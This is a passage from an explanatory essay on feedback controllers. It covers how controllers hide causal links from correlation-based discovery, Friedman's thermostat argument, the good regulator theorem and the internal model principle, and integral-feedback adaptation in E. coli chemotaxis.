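Weinberger accepts that controllers violate faithfulness and that such violations are common, but he thinks earlier discussions were wrong to describe these violations as cancelling paths. In an engine with a governor, a brief extra load sets off a long chain of causes and effects. Each event in the chain affects the next, but if the governor works, the load makes no difference to the engine's speed much later, so the two are uncorrelated.

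He thinks this does not harm causal inference as long as researchers use a model suited to the time scale they care about. Turning on an oven in a room with a thermostat warms the room briefly, but is not a cause of its long-run temperature. He even argues that we can make causal claims about complex systems only because so many small influences die out in this way.

This reply works for some questions about the car. On a long, steady climb the speed returns to the set speed, and the hill determines the throttle. The equilibrium graph therefore has an arrow from hill to throttle and none from throttle to speed, as the correlations suggest. It correctly predicts that the pedal will be lower on a steeper climb. But like the bathtub's equilibrium graph, it fails when someone holds fixed a quantity that would otherwise adjust, here by wedging the pedal in one position. Predicting the effect of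 wedging the pedal requires the short-run graph, and Kennaway's slow controller shows that observing the system away from equilibrium may not reveal that graph. Weinberger notes that nobody has systematically worked out which correlations such short-run models imply.

Jiji Zhang and Peter Spirtes proved that many failures of full faithfulness can be detected in the data if a milder condition, triangle faithfulness, holds. This condition concerns sets of three variables that are all directly linked. Kennaway's simulation with a varying set speed has one such set, and he found that six of the twelve correlations that the condition requires to be non-zero were zero. Zhang and Spirtes's proof covers only graphs without loops, so this result does not contradict them, but it shows that the milder condition would not make the method work here.

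Methods that allow loops have other restrictions. One, by Mark Voortman and colleagues, still relies on faithfulness, which they note fails when a system is in equilibrium. Another excludes variables that add up their own past changes, as an integral controller does. Its recommended interval between measurements is also long enough for short-term effects to die away, which removes the evidence of cause and effect.

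Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler (2026), in *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery*, say that cancellations are "very likely in practice due to the formation of control systems", and propose doing experiments first and looking at correlations afterwards. In their example, gene A affects gene C directly, and also affects gene B, which compensates so that C stays constant. Disabling A changes B but not C. If an experimenter disables B first, disabling A then changes C, which reveals the direct link. Their method assumes only that an intervention changes any effect it can reach by a single path. They prove that this is enough to recover the whole causal graph, given enough experiments on several variables at once.

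Their proof still excludes loops, and they model compensation as two cancelling paths, which Weinberger thinks misrepresents a controller. *TCD-Arena* (2026), which tests how well causal inference from time series works when its assumptions fail, also simulates failures of faithfulness with a second path that offsets the first. A method could therefore do well on this test and still fail on a car with cruise control. *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption* (2026) suggests relying less on exact tests of whether variables are independent. That could help with a weak but real correlation, like the 0.043 between hills and speed, but it would not help with throttle and speed, whose correlation gets closer to zero the longer one watches.

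### Milton Friedman's thermostat

Economists know this problem as Milton Friedman's thermostat, although the British economist Alan Walters had stated the idea by 1966 (Nelson 2007). Walters pointed out that if a central bank stabilised income growth perfectly, money growth would vary while income growth stayed constant. The two would be uncorrelated, even though the bank was using money growth to control income growth. Friedman was unimpressed by this kind of argument for years because he thought central banks' attempts at stabilisation usually made matters worse. By 2000 he had decided that the US Federal Reserve had become good at it.

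*The Fed's Thermostat* (Friedman, 2003) uses the identity MV = Py, where M is the quantity of money, V its velocity (how often it changes hands), P the price level and y the economy's output. Velocity rose to nearly 20 percent above its trend in 1997 and had returned to trend by 2003. To keep prices stable, the Federal Reserve had to offset these swings, so it held money growth to 3.2 percent a year while velocity was rising and let it reach 7.5 percent while velocity was falling. Inflation stayed low throughout. In terms of cruise control, money is the throttle, velocity is the hill and inflation is the speed. Anyone who looked only at money and prices would have seen money growth more than double with little change in inflation.

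Steady inflation does not prove that the central bank was controlling it, because inflation could have been steady for some other reason even if money had no effect on prices. Friedman's case depends on the years before the mid-1980s, when, he says, large swings in money growth produced large swings in inflation. Nelson adds that a weak correlation may mean either that policymakers are making good use of a stable relationship or that the relationship is changing, and that we cannot use the thermostat argument to tell which.

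Rowe denies that more elaborate statistics would help. If the driver is perfect, throttle and hill always move together, so a regression (an estimate of how much each variable contributes) cannot separate their effects on speed. If the driver is imperfect, he says, the regression picks up only the driver's errors. *Regression, Thermostats, Causal Inference* reaches the opposite conclusion for a householder who reads the outdoor temperature each morning and sets the heating to match. As long as the householder is a little careless, a regression correctly estimates the effects of both the weather and the heating.

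Both can be right, because they describe different controllers. The householder uses feedforward control, so mistakes in the setting are unrelated to whatever else is happening in the house, and each one is a small accidental experiment. A feedback controller responds to everything that affects the speed, including things the observer has not measured. In another of Kennaway's simulations, the observer can measure 90 percent of the variance in the disturbance, as if he knew the hills but not the wind. Kennaway's reported correlations imply that a regression would put the effects of throttle and hill on speed at about 2 percent of their true size, because the throttle movements that look like errors are corrections for the wind.

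In the one informative observation Rowe mentions, a driver on a very steep hill may press the pedal to the floor and still slow down. The effect of the hill then becomes visible because the controller has reached its limit.

### Pushing on the speed

An experimenter can disconnect the cruise control and move the throttle on a flat road, without waiting for a steep hill, and immediately see that the throttle affects the speed. This works because disconnecting the controller breaks the feedback loop. Setting the speed while the cruise control is running is harder. Kennaway points out that the experimenter will either overpower the controller, which puts it into a state it would not normally be in, or fail and only add another disturbance.

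William Powers, who argued that behaviour in general is the control of perception, turned this second outcome into a method, the test for the controlled variable. The experimenter guesses that a system is controlling some quantity and applies a disturbance that should change it, but is small and slow enough for a controller to handle. If the quantity changes much less than expected, something may be opposing the disturbance. The experimenter then looks for whatever is changing to oppose it, which is probably the controller's output. In this test, a missing correlation between the disturbance and the quantity is evidence of a causal connection.

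Kennaway illustrates the test with an exercise. A cruise control is holding a car at 50 miles per hour by moving the accelerator pedal. It should disengage when the driver brakes, but the switch has failed. What happens if the driver brakes gently?

Suppose the brake alone would take 8 miles per hour off the car's speed, and the cruise control is an integral controller with a gain of 0.5 per second. In the simple model used above, the speed drops to 42, returns to about 47 after two seconds, and is within half a mile per hour of 50 after six. Meanwhile, the controller lowers the accelerator pedal far enough to add 8 miles per hour. If the driver keeps braking with the same force, the car stays at 50.

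Now suppose the driver keeps braking to hold the car at 40. The error stays at 10 miles per hour, so each second the controller opens the throttle enough to add another 5. The driver has to brake harder and harder, until the brakes are working against the engine's full power. When the driver releases the brake, the car will shoot past 50, because the accumulated error shrinks only while the car is above the set speed.

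The pedal's movement is an essential part of the evidence, because worn-out brakes would also leave the speed at 50 but the pedal would stay where it was. To check further, the experimenter can disconnect the pedal and brake again with the same force. If the car now slows down, the pedal's movement had been keeping the speed up.

### What the push reveals

This gives an observer good evidence that the car has a goal, in the limited sense of a value that it maintains against interference. The goal of 50 miles per hour is a fact about the car's behavior that anyone can discover by braking gently. The experimenter can also find out more exactly what the car is controlling. If its sensor counts turns of the wheels, fitting wheels 5 percent larger will make the car travel at 52.5 miles per hour. The controller will not correct this, because it controls how fast the wheels turn, and controls the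 speed over the ground only as long as the wheels stay the same size. A failure to find control is harder to interpret, because a push that is too strong or too sudden will make a controlled quantity look uncontrolled.

The test also helps identify what the controller senses. A cruise control that measured only disturbances, using a gradient sensor to choose throttle settings from a table, would not respond to a foot on the brake, and the car would slow down. If the car returns to 50, the controller must be sensing the speed or something that depends on it.

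A controller could pass this test without containing any knowledge of what throttles do. An integral controller returns the car to 50 by adding up speed errors. A more elaborate one might store the car's weight and engine power, work out the braking force from how quickly the car slowed, and calculate the throttle setting that would balance it. Both would pass, and with suitable settings nobody could tell them apart by braking. Pressing the brake changes the disturbance but not the throttle's effect on speed, so neither controller has to handle a change in that effect. Testing whether they could would require reversing the throttle linkage, as in the reversed-heater test, and even a controller that passed might not store any fact about throttles.

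## Whether every good regulator must contain a model

Braking gently can show that a cruise control holds 50 miles per hour, but not whether it stores any facts about throttles. A proof that every controller that works well must contain a model could settle the matter without further experiments. Thobani's *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* gives examples of psychologists, neuroscientists and roboticists who have cited two results as proof of this: the good regulator theorem of 1970 and the internal model principle, which control theorists developed later that decade. Both use "model" in a technical sense much weaker than the everyday one, and neither requires a controller to contain the fact that heaters heat.

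### The good regulator theorem

Engineers often begin designing a regulator, or controller, by modelling the system it will regulate, such as the traffic around an airport. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to prove that this step is necessary, not just helpful. They also hoped to learn about brains. If every good regulator must be a model, then a brain that keeps an animal alive must model the animal's surroundings, and neuroscientists can look for that model.

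The proof concerns three variables. S is the state of the system that needs regulating, R is the regulator's action, and Z is the outcome, which S and R jointly determine. (This S has nothing to do with the integral controller's running sum, for which earlier equations used the same letter.) Conant and Ashby count regulation as successful when the outcome varies as little as possible. They measure the variation by its entropy,

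H(Z) = Σ p(z) log₂(1/p(z))

where p(z) is the probability of the outcome z. Entropy is zero if the same outcome always occurs, and it rises as the probability spreads over more outcomes.

Suppose the weather is mild, cool or cold, each on a third of days, and a heater has three settings. The table gives the state of the room for each combination of weather and setting.

| Heater setting | Mild day | Cool day | Cold day |
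|---|---|---|---|
| Off | comfortable | chilly | chilly |
| Low | comfortable | comfortable | chilly |
| High | hot | hot | comfortable |

A regulator that chooses off on mild days, low on cool days and high on cold days keeps the room comfortable every day, so the entropy is zero. If it instead tosses a coin between high and low on cold days, the room is comfortable on five days in six and chilly on the sixth, and the entropy is 0.65 bits. Shifting probability from a rarer outcome to a more common one always lowers entropy, so the regulator would do better by always choosing high on cold days. The same reasoning rules out any coin toss between actions that lead to different outcomes. This is the main step of the proof, and it shows that with a best regulator, S alone determines the outcome.

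On a mild day the room is comfortable whether the heater is off or low, so a regulator could choose between the two at random and still achieve zero entropy. Conant and Ashby exclude such regulators as unnecessarily complex. Each remaining regulator takes exactly one action in each state, so its action is a function of S. They conclude that the simplest of the best regulators is a model of the system, in the sense that its actions are the system's states "seen through a mapping".

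This result is much weaker than the paper's title. A regulator that tosses the harmless coin is just as good and is not a model, as Conant and Ashby concede. That regulator may be no harder to build, since Thobani points out that removing noise from a device can take extra work. The mapping can also lose almost all information about the system. The heater in the table works equally well if it runs on low on both mild and cool days, and its setting then reveals only whether the day is cold. Thobani's extreme example is a golf green that slopes so that the ball always ends up in the hole. Any angle of the putter works, so the simplest regulator keeps it at one angle, say 63 degrees. A constant is a function of anything, including the position of the hole, so the putter counts as a model of where the hole is.

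Low entropy is also a strange measure of success, because a regulator that held a living room at 50 degrees would score as well as one that held it at 20.

More importantly for the thermostat, the theorem does not require the regulator to contain any information about what the heater does. Only the designer needs that information, which is in the table. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, a regulator that still goes from off to low to high as the weather gets colder will chill the room most on the coldest days. But its action is still a function of the weather, so in Conant and Ashby's sense it models the weather exactly as well as before.

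### Whether the theorem covers a thermostat

Conant and Ashby consider controllers that respond to error "primitive and demonstrably inferior". In their example, a cow's body generates more heat when its brain detects that its blood has cooled. But nerves in the skin detect cold air earlier, so the body can usually act before the blood cools at all. A controller that waits for an error can never reduce the variation to zero, so they mostly discuss controllers that sense the cause of a disturbance, although they say the theorem covers both kinds.

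Among the controllers for the heated room, the feedforward rule u = 0.1(20 − Tout) fits the theorem best. It uses the measured outside temperature, assigns exactly one action to each value, and keeps the room at 20 unless someone opens a window.

Kennaway objects that an ordinary thermostat does not fit the theorem. The thermostat senses the temperature of the room, which is the outcome Z. If S is the weather, the thermostat does not sense it, so the diagram of causes needs an arrow from Z back to the regulator R and none from S to R. The theorem's diagram has no such loop. If Kennaway is right, the theorem does not apply to any controller that senses the quantity it controls.

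A common reply is that one can unroll the loop in time. The temperature at noon affects what the heater does just after noon, which affects the temperature a minute later, and so on. No arrow in the unrolled diagram points backwards, so one can apply the theorem to each step separately, with the present temperature as part of S. Kennaway rejects this because a room has no natural time step. The diagram is also infinite, and people can reason about it only by using the fact that every step repeats the one before, which in his view is still reasoning about a loop.

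Unrolling helps very little here, although it is a legitimate technique and digital controllers do work in steps. The proof assumes that the regulator senses the whole of S. The temperature a minute from now depends on the air outside as well as the air inside, and the thermostat senses only the air inside. Even if we let S be the inside temperature alone, the theorem implies only that the simplest best controller responds to each temperature in one definite way. The rule u = 0.4(20 − T) does that, but so does u = −0.4(20 − T), which drives a heated room away from 20. An on-off thermostat does not meet this condition. If it switches on at 20 and off at 21, then at 20.5 it may be on or off, depending on which limit the temperature reached last.

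### When limited memory forces a model

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) says that Conant and Ashby's title and summary may be the most misleading he has seen on a mathematics paper. One of his objections is that their regulator receives S directly, so a device that copied its input to its output would count as a model.

Wentworth therefore gives the regulator an indirect input X, such as a set of instrument readings. If X is enough to work out S, the simplest optimal regulator's action is still a function of S. If X leaves S uncertain, the action is a function of the probabilities of the possible values of S, given X. In this version, he measures success by expected utility, the average value of the outcomes, instead of low entropy. The regulator then behaves as if it had calculated the probabilities and acted on them, but it may not have calculated anything, because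 its designer could have worked out the right action for every reading in advance.

To get a real model, Wentworth adds a bottleneck. The regulator receives an input X, stores some information about it as M, and then loses access to X. Later it receives a second input, Y, which determines its task. It must then choose its action using only M and Y.

Suppose a greenhouse controller receives a weather forecast each morning and stores a note about it. In the evening it learns which plants are inside and decides whether to heat the greenhouse overnight. Of the four possible forecasts, "clear" and "still" both mean an 80 percent chance of frost, "cloudy" means 30 percent, and "rain" means 10 percent. If losing the plants would cost twice as much as a night's heating, heating is worthwhile when the chance of frost is above 50 percent. For this task alone, the note needs only two values. If the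 plants are worth five times the cost of heating on some evenings, heating is then worthwhile above 20 percent, so the note must also distinguish "cloudy" from "rain". The smallest note that always leads to the best decision therefore has three values, one for each chance of frost, and does not distinguish "clear" from "still".

Wentworth's proof works the same way. If two inputs imply the same probabilities for S, the same actions are best after both, so a regulator that stores as little as possible will not distinguish them. It has to distinguish inputs that imply different probabilities, provided the tasks are varied enough that the best action sometimes differs. M therefore matches the probabilities one to one, although it may encode them in any way.

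This is a much more substantial sense of "model", close to explicit knowledge, because a distinct part of the system stores information that the system uses for more than one purpose. That information can include causal facts. If it is uncertain whether a controller is connected to a heater or a cooler, S can include that uncertainty, and M must then reflect any evidence about it that matters to some task.

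But Wentworth's theorem applies only if the regulator acts optimally, faces sufficiently varied tasks, and stores no more than it needs. A greenhouse controller with plenty of memory could save the forecast word for word and work out nothing from it until the evening. A room thermostat has a single task and stores only whether it is on, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a model inside it.

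### The internal model principle

*The internal model principle of control theory* (Wonham and Francis, 1976) gives a more rigorous result that applies to feedback in linear systems, like the heated room. According to the summary in *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025), if a controller completely cancels every disturbance of a certain kind, and continues to do so when the plant changes somewhat, it must contain a copy of whatever process generates disturbances of that kind. The copy is an integrator for constant disturbances and an oscillator for sine waves.

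An integrator keeps its value when nothing is added, so by itself it generates a constant. The integral controller's running sum is an integrator, which proportional control lacks. Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, notes that feedback without an internal model can reduce the final error only by reacting more strongly.

Constant weather is rare, though. Suppose that the outside temperature rises and falls in a sine wave, between 5 and 15 degrees, once every 24 hours. The controller that combined the proportional term with the running sum now leaves the room swinging by about a degree on either side of 20. To remove the swing, the designer can add two more stored numbers, a and b:

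da/dt = ωb + 0.1(20 − T)

db/dt = −ωa

Here ω is 2π/24 per hour, and the controller adds a to the heating. When the error is zero, a still rises and falls in a sine wave once every 24 hours. A nonzero error gradually changes the size and timing of that wave. Over a few days the swing in the room's temperature dies away. By then a varies by 0.5 degrees per hour in each direction, which exactly offsets the extra heat the room loses on cold nights and the heat it saves on warm afternoons.

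The principle holds because a constant room temperature gives the controller no further information about the weather. The error stays at zero day and night, yet the heating must keep rising and falling. The controller has to generate this rhythm internally because it receives no outside signal for when to change the heating.

The feedforward controller could also hold the room at 20 without an oscillator, but only until someone opened a window. The controller with the oscillator would then double the size of its wave and bring the room back to a constant 20. This is why the principle requires the controller to keep working when the plant changes.

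The controller copies the pattern of the disturbance. If the weather went through two cycles a day instead of one, the same controller would leave a swing of nearly a degree. If somebody replaced the heater with a cooler, the controller would still contain its integrator and its 24-hour oscillator, but it would drive the room further and further from 20. Whether the device heats or cools affects only the direction in which the controller's corrections push the temperature, towards the set point or away from it. Ruffini explains that the designer needs to know about the plant to make the loop stable, but that the internal model the principle requires is a model of the disturbances.

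The principle does not apply to an ordinary on-off thermostat, because it never holds the temperature exactly constant. The temperature drifts between two limits, and Ruffini notes that the thermostat has no integrator. The principle does not apply to Watt's governor either, because it lets the engine run slower under a heavier load.

Ruffini has proved a different theorem that does cover the thermostat. He measures the complexity of a record of the room's temperature by the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. He calls a regulator good if the record is simpler with it on than off. He then considers all the pairs of worlds and regulators that could have produced the simpler record, treating shorter programs as more probable. The more the regulator simplifies the record, the less probable it is that the world and the regulator share little information. Each missing bit of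 shared information roughly halves the probability.

In this sense, Ruffini says, a thermostat's rule contains a very compressed model that includes the fact that heating raises the temperature. This resembles the information-based definition that one of Kennaway's readers proposed, and is a reasonable way to define built-in knowledge precisely. But the theorem does not imply that any part of the thermostat represents that fact. Like entropy, the measure also does not depend on the target.

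### How much the principle assumes

Wonham later extended the internal model principle to almost any system, linear or not, that changes state in discrete steps. He divides the system into the plant, the controller and an outside world that produces the disturbances. The proof needs four assumptions. First, the system eventually settles, so that the state of the outside world determines the states of the plant and the controller. Second, the error is zero once the system has settled. Third, while the error is zero, the controller's next state depends only on its present state. Fourth, someone who watched the controller for long enough could work out the state of the outside world.

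Suppose two different states of the world were paired with the same controller state. Since the error is zero, the controller would go through the same sequence of states in both cases from then on. Nobody could then tell from the controller which state the world had been in, which contradicts the last assumption. So each state of the world has its own controller state, and the two change together. If the weather cycles through three states, the controller must cycle through at least three states in a matching order.

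Critics complain that the assumptions already contain the conclusion. Once we assume that the controller runs by itself and that its states reveal the state of the world, it is unsurprising that the controller runs in parallel with the world. Defenders usually reply that good controllers do meet these assumptions. Wonham also outlines a second proof, which derives the assumption that the controller runs by itself from its ability to cope with changes in the plant and the outside world. This only partly answers the critics, because he still has to assume that the controller's states reveal the state of the world and that the possible changes are varied enough.

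Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, doubt that many real controllers meet the assumptions. If random disturbances keep arriving and the target is a range of temperatures, a controller has to keep reacting to stay within that range, so it never runs by itself. They also find it hard to justify the assumption that the state of the outside world determines everything else. Without that assumption, they can prove only that the controller models the whole system, including the plant and the controller itself.

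They add that the word "internal" is misleading. In their definition, a model is a mapping between two systems, and it belongs to a designer's description of them, not to any mechanism in the controller. The outside world may also be part of that description. Baltieri and colleagues quote Wonham's remark that it is a "convenient fiction" by which a designer specifies which disturbances the controller should handle, such as sine waves, without assuming that a real machine generates them.

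Two accurate clocks in different towns also move in step, so by this standard each models the other, even though moving the hands of one has no effect on the other. The theorem also describes the controller only while the room is at 20. When something changes the temperature, the controller must bring it back to 20, and whether it succeeds depends on what the heater does.

### Springs, rocks and usable predictions

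Thobani argues that far too many things count as models under the internal model principle. One counterexample is a bicycle's suspension spring on bumpy ground. The ground is the outside world, the frame is the plant and the spring is the controller. Each ground height produces a different spring length. The ground gradually levels out, and regulation counts as perfect once it is level. The spring therefore satisfies the principle's conditions, although it merely yields to the ground beneath it. Nothing uses the spring's length to predict the ground, and the spring carries information about the ground only while the ground presses on it.

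One could exclude the spring by requiring that the outside world have no effect on the controller while regulation is perfect. Thobani shows that this is not enough by describing a rock on a beach where high and low waves alternate. If the first wave is high, it throws the rock up the beach, out of reach of later waves. If it is low, it drags the rock down to the seabed. Either way the rock stays there, so its position records whether the first wave was high or low. The rock is also slightly radioactive, and its radioactivity changes predictably, so it can serve as a clock.

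The rock's states can be divided into two groups, A and B. The rock is in A if it is on the beach an even number of waves after the first, or on the seabed an odd number after the first, and in B otherwise. It is then in A exactly when the current wave is high. It meets the conditions, although it regulates nothing and has no use for information about waves.

The argument depends on how the rock's states are grouped. Thobani points out that to predict waves from the rock, a person would need a way to recognise states A and B without looking at the waves. The clock never repeats, so a full list of the states in each group would be infinitely long. This reply is less convincing for such a simple pattern, because a person who could read the clock could easily work out whether the number of waves was odd or even. But that person would have to know that the waves alternate, since the rock provides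 only the time and a record of the first wave.

Thobani suggests that a genuine model must have variables that an agent, such as a controller or a person, uses to make predictions about the thing modelled. This resembles Bechtel's requirement that a representation have a user. The 24-hour oscillator comes much closer to meeting Thobani's requirement than the spring or the rock does. The controller uses the oscillator's value to set the heating. If the sensor got stuck at 20, the oscillator would still add heat at night and reduce it in the afternoon, and the room would stay at 20 as long as the weather followed its usual pattern. But the prediction is about the weather, not about what the heater does.

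This also shows that some controllers covered by the principle may have genuine models. Thobani argues that we cannot use the theorem to identify which ones do, so people who think that brains need models must support that claim with other evidence.

### Beliefs for every regulator

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025), Virgo, Biehl and colleagues drop most of the earlier assumptions and define "model" differently. Their theorem applies to anything that keeps a situation within bounds, whether it regulates its surroundings, as a thermostat does, or itself, as an animal does. They conclude that an observer can always interpret such a regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as new readings arrive.

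A simple thermostat shows how this works. Suppose a room gets one degree warmer each minute the heater is on and one degree colder each minute it is off. After each change, the thermostat reads the new temperature. It switches the heater on at 19 degrees or below, off at 21 or above, and otherwise leaves it as it is.

The observer first chooses a "good set", which contains all the acceptable situations, here those in which the room is between 19 and 21 degrees. Next the observer looks for a "regulating set", a group of good situations that the system never leaves once it is in one of them. Four situations form such a set: on at 19, on at 20, off at 21, and off at 20. Each leads to the next, and the last leads back to the first.

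The "belief map" then assigns to each thermostat state every temperature that occurs with it in the regulating set. When the thermostat is on, it "believes" that the room is at 19 or 20, and when it is off, 20 or 21.

These beliefs change as a careful reasoner's would. Someone who knew the room was at 19 or 20 and the heater was on could infer that the next reading would be 20 or 21. After a reading of 21, the reasoner would know the room was at 21. The thermostat responds to the same reading by switching off, and then "believes" that the room is at 20 or 21. This belief is less precise than the reasoner's, but Virgo and colleagues allow a reasoner to forget details as long as the belief doesn't rule out anything still possible.

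The general proof follows the same steps. If the regulator's present belief allows a state of the environment, then by definition that state and the regulator's state together form a situation in the regulating set. The next situation is also in the set, so the regulator's next belief must allow the environment's next state. The new belief therefore allows every state that a careful reasoner would still consider possible. Since every situation in the regulating set is good, the regulator always "believes" that it is meeting its goal. The proof also works in reverse, so if an observer can consistently ascribe such beliefs about the actual environment to a system, that system is a good regulator.

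Virgo and colleagues emphasise that the observer decides what counts as the agent, what its goal is, and which regulating set to use. They present the result as making Dennett's approach to belief mathematically precise, and they agree with him that the underlying patterns are real. In the example, the observer also supplies the rule that heating warms the room by a degree a minute, which is not in the thermostat.

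If a cooler replaces the heater, no regulating set exists, so the thermostat is no longer a good regulator and the theorem does not apply. An observer may still ascribe the old beliefs to it, because those beliefs need not be about the real environment. Suppose the thermostat is on and the room is at 20. It "expects" a reading of 20 or 21 but gets 19, which its beliefs imply is impossible. The definition does not restrict what a regulator may believe after an impossible reading, so the thermostat stays on and continues to "believe" that the room is at 19 or 20, even when the temperature has fallen to 15.

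### What a doorstop knows

The theorem applies even to a doorstop, which Virgo and colleagues treat as a regulator with only one state. An observer can therefore attribute only one belief to it, that the environment is somewhere in the regulating set. The environment never leaves that set, so the belief is always true and never has to change. They call this model trivial. Their example at the other extreme is a detective who searches for clues and questions witnesses until only one suspect is left. The detective's beliefs change with each discovery, and an interpretation that left them out would not explain how the detective solves the case. Because some models are trivial, Virgo and colleagues reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designers should always begin by building a model.

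If a doorstop can have a model in this sense, having one is no evidence of knowledge. Doorstops also do their job well, so good performance alone can't prove that a regulator contains more than a doorstop does. To prove more, one has to assume something that is not true of doorstops. Wentworth assumes varied tasks and limited memory, and the internal model principle assumes that the controller perfectly cancels a disturbance without receiving any further signal from it.

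The beliefs an observer ascribes could still help to compare regulators, since some regulators' beliefs depend more on their state than others' do. A doorstop has the same single belief whatever its state. The thermostat has two beliefs, which overlap at 20 degrees, so its state carries a little information about the temperature. The detective has a great many beliefs. Virgo and colleagues do not yet offer a measure of this dependence, and say that much remains to be worked out.

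Such a measure would show how much a regulator's state reveals about the present state of its environment, but not whether the regulator knows how the environment works. The thermostat's beliefs about the temperature change from minute to minute, but the rule that heating warms the room is a fixed part of the observer's interpretation. No state of the thermostat corresponds to the rule being true or to its being false. The thermostat doesn't know the rule any more than the doorstop does, and its wiring suits a heater as a wedge suits the gap under a door.

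## Controllers that no engineer tuned: a bacterium and Ashby's homeostat

A thermostat suits its heater because the engineer who designed it knew that heaters give off heat. The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* also uses a controller, to find food, but no engineer designed it. The controller's success depends on causal facts that nobody knew while it evolved.

### How a bacterium finds food

*E. coli* swims roughly straight for about a second (a run), then flails for about a tenth of a second (a tumble) and sets off in a random new direction. The cell is too small to compare the concentration of a chemical at its two ends. Biocircuits' *Exact adaptation in the chemotaxis pathway* explains that it compares concentrations over time instead. If the concentration of an attractant, such as a nutrient, rises while the cell swims, the cell tumbles less often, so its runs last longer.

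The cell drifts towards the food because its runs in that direction last longer, even though it never chooses a direction. Suppose it swims back and forth along a line at 20 micrometres a second, with runs of 1.1 seconds towards the food and 0.9 seconds away from it. Its average speed towards the food is then nearly 2 micrometres a second, allowing for the time it spends tumbling.

The signal starts at receptors on the cell's surface, which can be active or inactive. Active receptors set off a chain of reactions that makes the cell tumble. An attractant makes receptors less likely to be active, so more attractant means fewer tumbles.

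But after a few minutes at a steady concentration, the cell tumbles about as often as it did before. Without this adaptation, a cell in a rich patch would hardly ever tumble and could not detect whether its surroundings were still improving. The adaptation works across concentrations that differ by a factor of 100,000. It depends on methyl groups, small chemical tags that make a receptor more active. The enzyme CheR adds the tags, and the enzyme CheB removes them.

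### An integral controller made of proteins

For adaptation to be exact, the tags must make up for whatever the attractant has done, at any concentration. Early models achieved this by giving the reaction rates precisely matched values. Barkai and Leibler (1997), in *Robustness in simple biochemical networks*, proposed a mechanism that works without such matching. In its simplest form, CheR adds tags at a constant rate and CheB removes them only from active receptors:

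dm/dt = R − BA/(K + A)

Here m is the amount of tagging and A is the receptors' activity. R is the rate at which CheR adds tags, B is the fastest rate at which CheB can remove them, and K is a constant. Tagging stops changing only when A = KR/(B − R), and this formula does not contain the concentration of attractant.

With R = 1, B = 3 and K = 1, the activity settles at 0.5. If a dose of attractant halves it to 0.25, CheB removes tags at a rate of 0.6 instead of 1, while CheR still adds them at 1. Tags accumulate and raise the activity back to 0.5. If CheB also removed tags from inactive receptors, the removal rate would depend on the number of tags as well as on the activity, and the activity would settle lower at higher attractant concentrations.

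The tags therefore do the same job as the running sum in the integral room controller. In *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control* (2000), Yi, Huang and colleagues showed that integral control is inherent in the structure of Barkai and Leibler's model. They also argued that any mechanism needs some form of integral control to adapt perfectly when its parameters vary, much as the internal model principle requires an integrator for constant disturbances.

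Barkai and Leibler tested a fuller version of the model by randomly changing all its parameters by a factor of two. More than 80 percent of the altered models still came within 15 percent of perfect adaptation, but the time they took to adapt varied widely.

Alon, Surette and colleagues found the same pattern in living cells (*Robustness in bacterial chemotaxis*, 1999). They engineered bacteria in which they could set the amount of CheR, added a large dose of attractant, and counted tumbles under a microscope. The table gives some of their results, as Biocircuits read them off the published graphs. Precision compares the tumbling rate before the dose with the rate after adaptation, and a value of 1 means the two are equal.

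| CheR (normal = 1) | Tumbles per second | Minutes to adapt | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.19 | 22 | 1.13 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 13 | 1.16 |
| 1.2 | 0.40 | 9 | 0.82 |
| 2.2 | 0.50 | 5 | 0.83 |
| 5.7 | 0.65 | 1 | 0.98 |

From the first row to the last, the amount of CheR rises 14-fold, the tumbling rate more than triples, and adaptation becomes 22 times faster. Precision stays within about 20 percent of 1 and shows no clear trend. Cells with no CheR did not tumble. So evolution had to produce the right arrangement of reactions, but not exact amounts of each protein.

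*Imprecision of Adaptation in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis* (Neumann, Vladimirov and colleagues, 2014) found that adaptation becomes less precise at higher concentrations. One would expect this, because a receptor has only a few places for tags. Once they are full, the cell can't compensate any further, like a heater already at full power.

### What the cell holds steady

The set point in this circuit is a level of receptor activity. The amounts of the two enzymes determine that level, so cells with more CheR tumble more often. No part of the cell stores the set point. In this respect the circuit resembles Weinberger's bathtub, with CheR as the tap, the tags as the water, and CheB as the drain.

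The circuit has no set point for food. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (Pezzulo and Levin, 2026) uses "goal" for any preferred state towards which a system moves, and says that a bacterium's goals extend only to such things as the local concentration of sugar. This circuit, however, has no preferred concentration. The cell climbs towards food because its tumbling rate temporarily departs from the usual value. If the cell adapted instantly, its tumbling rate would stay constant and it would make no progress towards food.

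A bacterium relies on at least two facts to find food. Continuing in a direction that has brought more attractant will probably bring still more, and attractants usually come with something the cell can use. If either fact stopped being true, the cell would have to change its response to keep finding food.

### Reversing the bacterium

Experimenters cannot easily change what swimming does, but they can produce a similar reversal by changing the receptor. Bi, Jin and Sourjik (2018), in *Inverted signaling by bacterial chemotaxis receptors*, lengthened the part of an *E. coli* receptor that crosses the cell's outer layers. With one extra amino acid, the cells still responded to the chemical MeAsp as an attractant. With two or three extra, MeAsp activated the receptors instead of inhibiting them. In a gradient of MeAsp, cells with two extra amino acids drifted away from the source.

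Adaptation did not correct this. The altered cells responded in the wrong direction with or without the enzymes that add and remove tags. Those enzymes, CheR and CheB, can return the receptors' activity to its usual level, but they do not detect whether the cell is getting closer to food. A single cell therefore fails this version of the reversed-heater test. Similar failures occur in nature. *Inversion of a behavioral response in bacterial chemotaxis* (Khan, Macnab and colleagues, 1978) describes mutants of *Salmonella* that swam away from attractants and towards repellents.

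Whether a cell swims towards food or away from it depends on how the links in its signalling chain combine, so nobody could tell the direction from one link alone. According to *Design and Diversity in Bacterial Chemotaxis* (Rao, Kirby and Arkin, 2004), the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* behaves almost exactly like *E. coli*, but two of its links work the other way round. Attractants increase the internal signal instead of decreasing it, and the signal promotes runs instead of tumbles. If a biologist deletes the protein that carries the signal to the motor, *E. coli* only runs and *B. subtilis* only tumbles. In an intact *B. subtilis* cell the two reversals cancel, so it still swims towards attractants.

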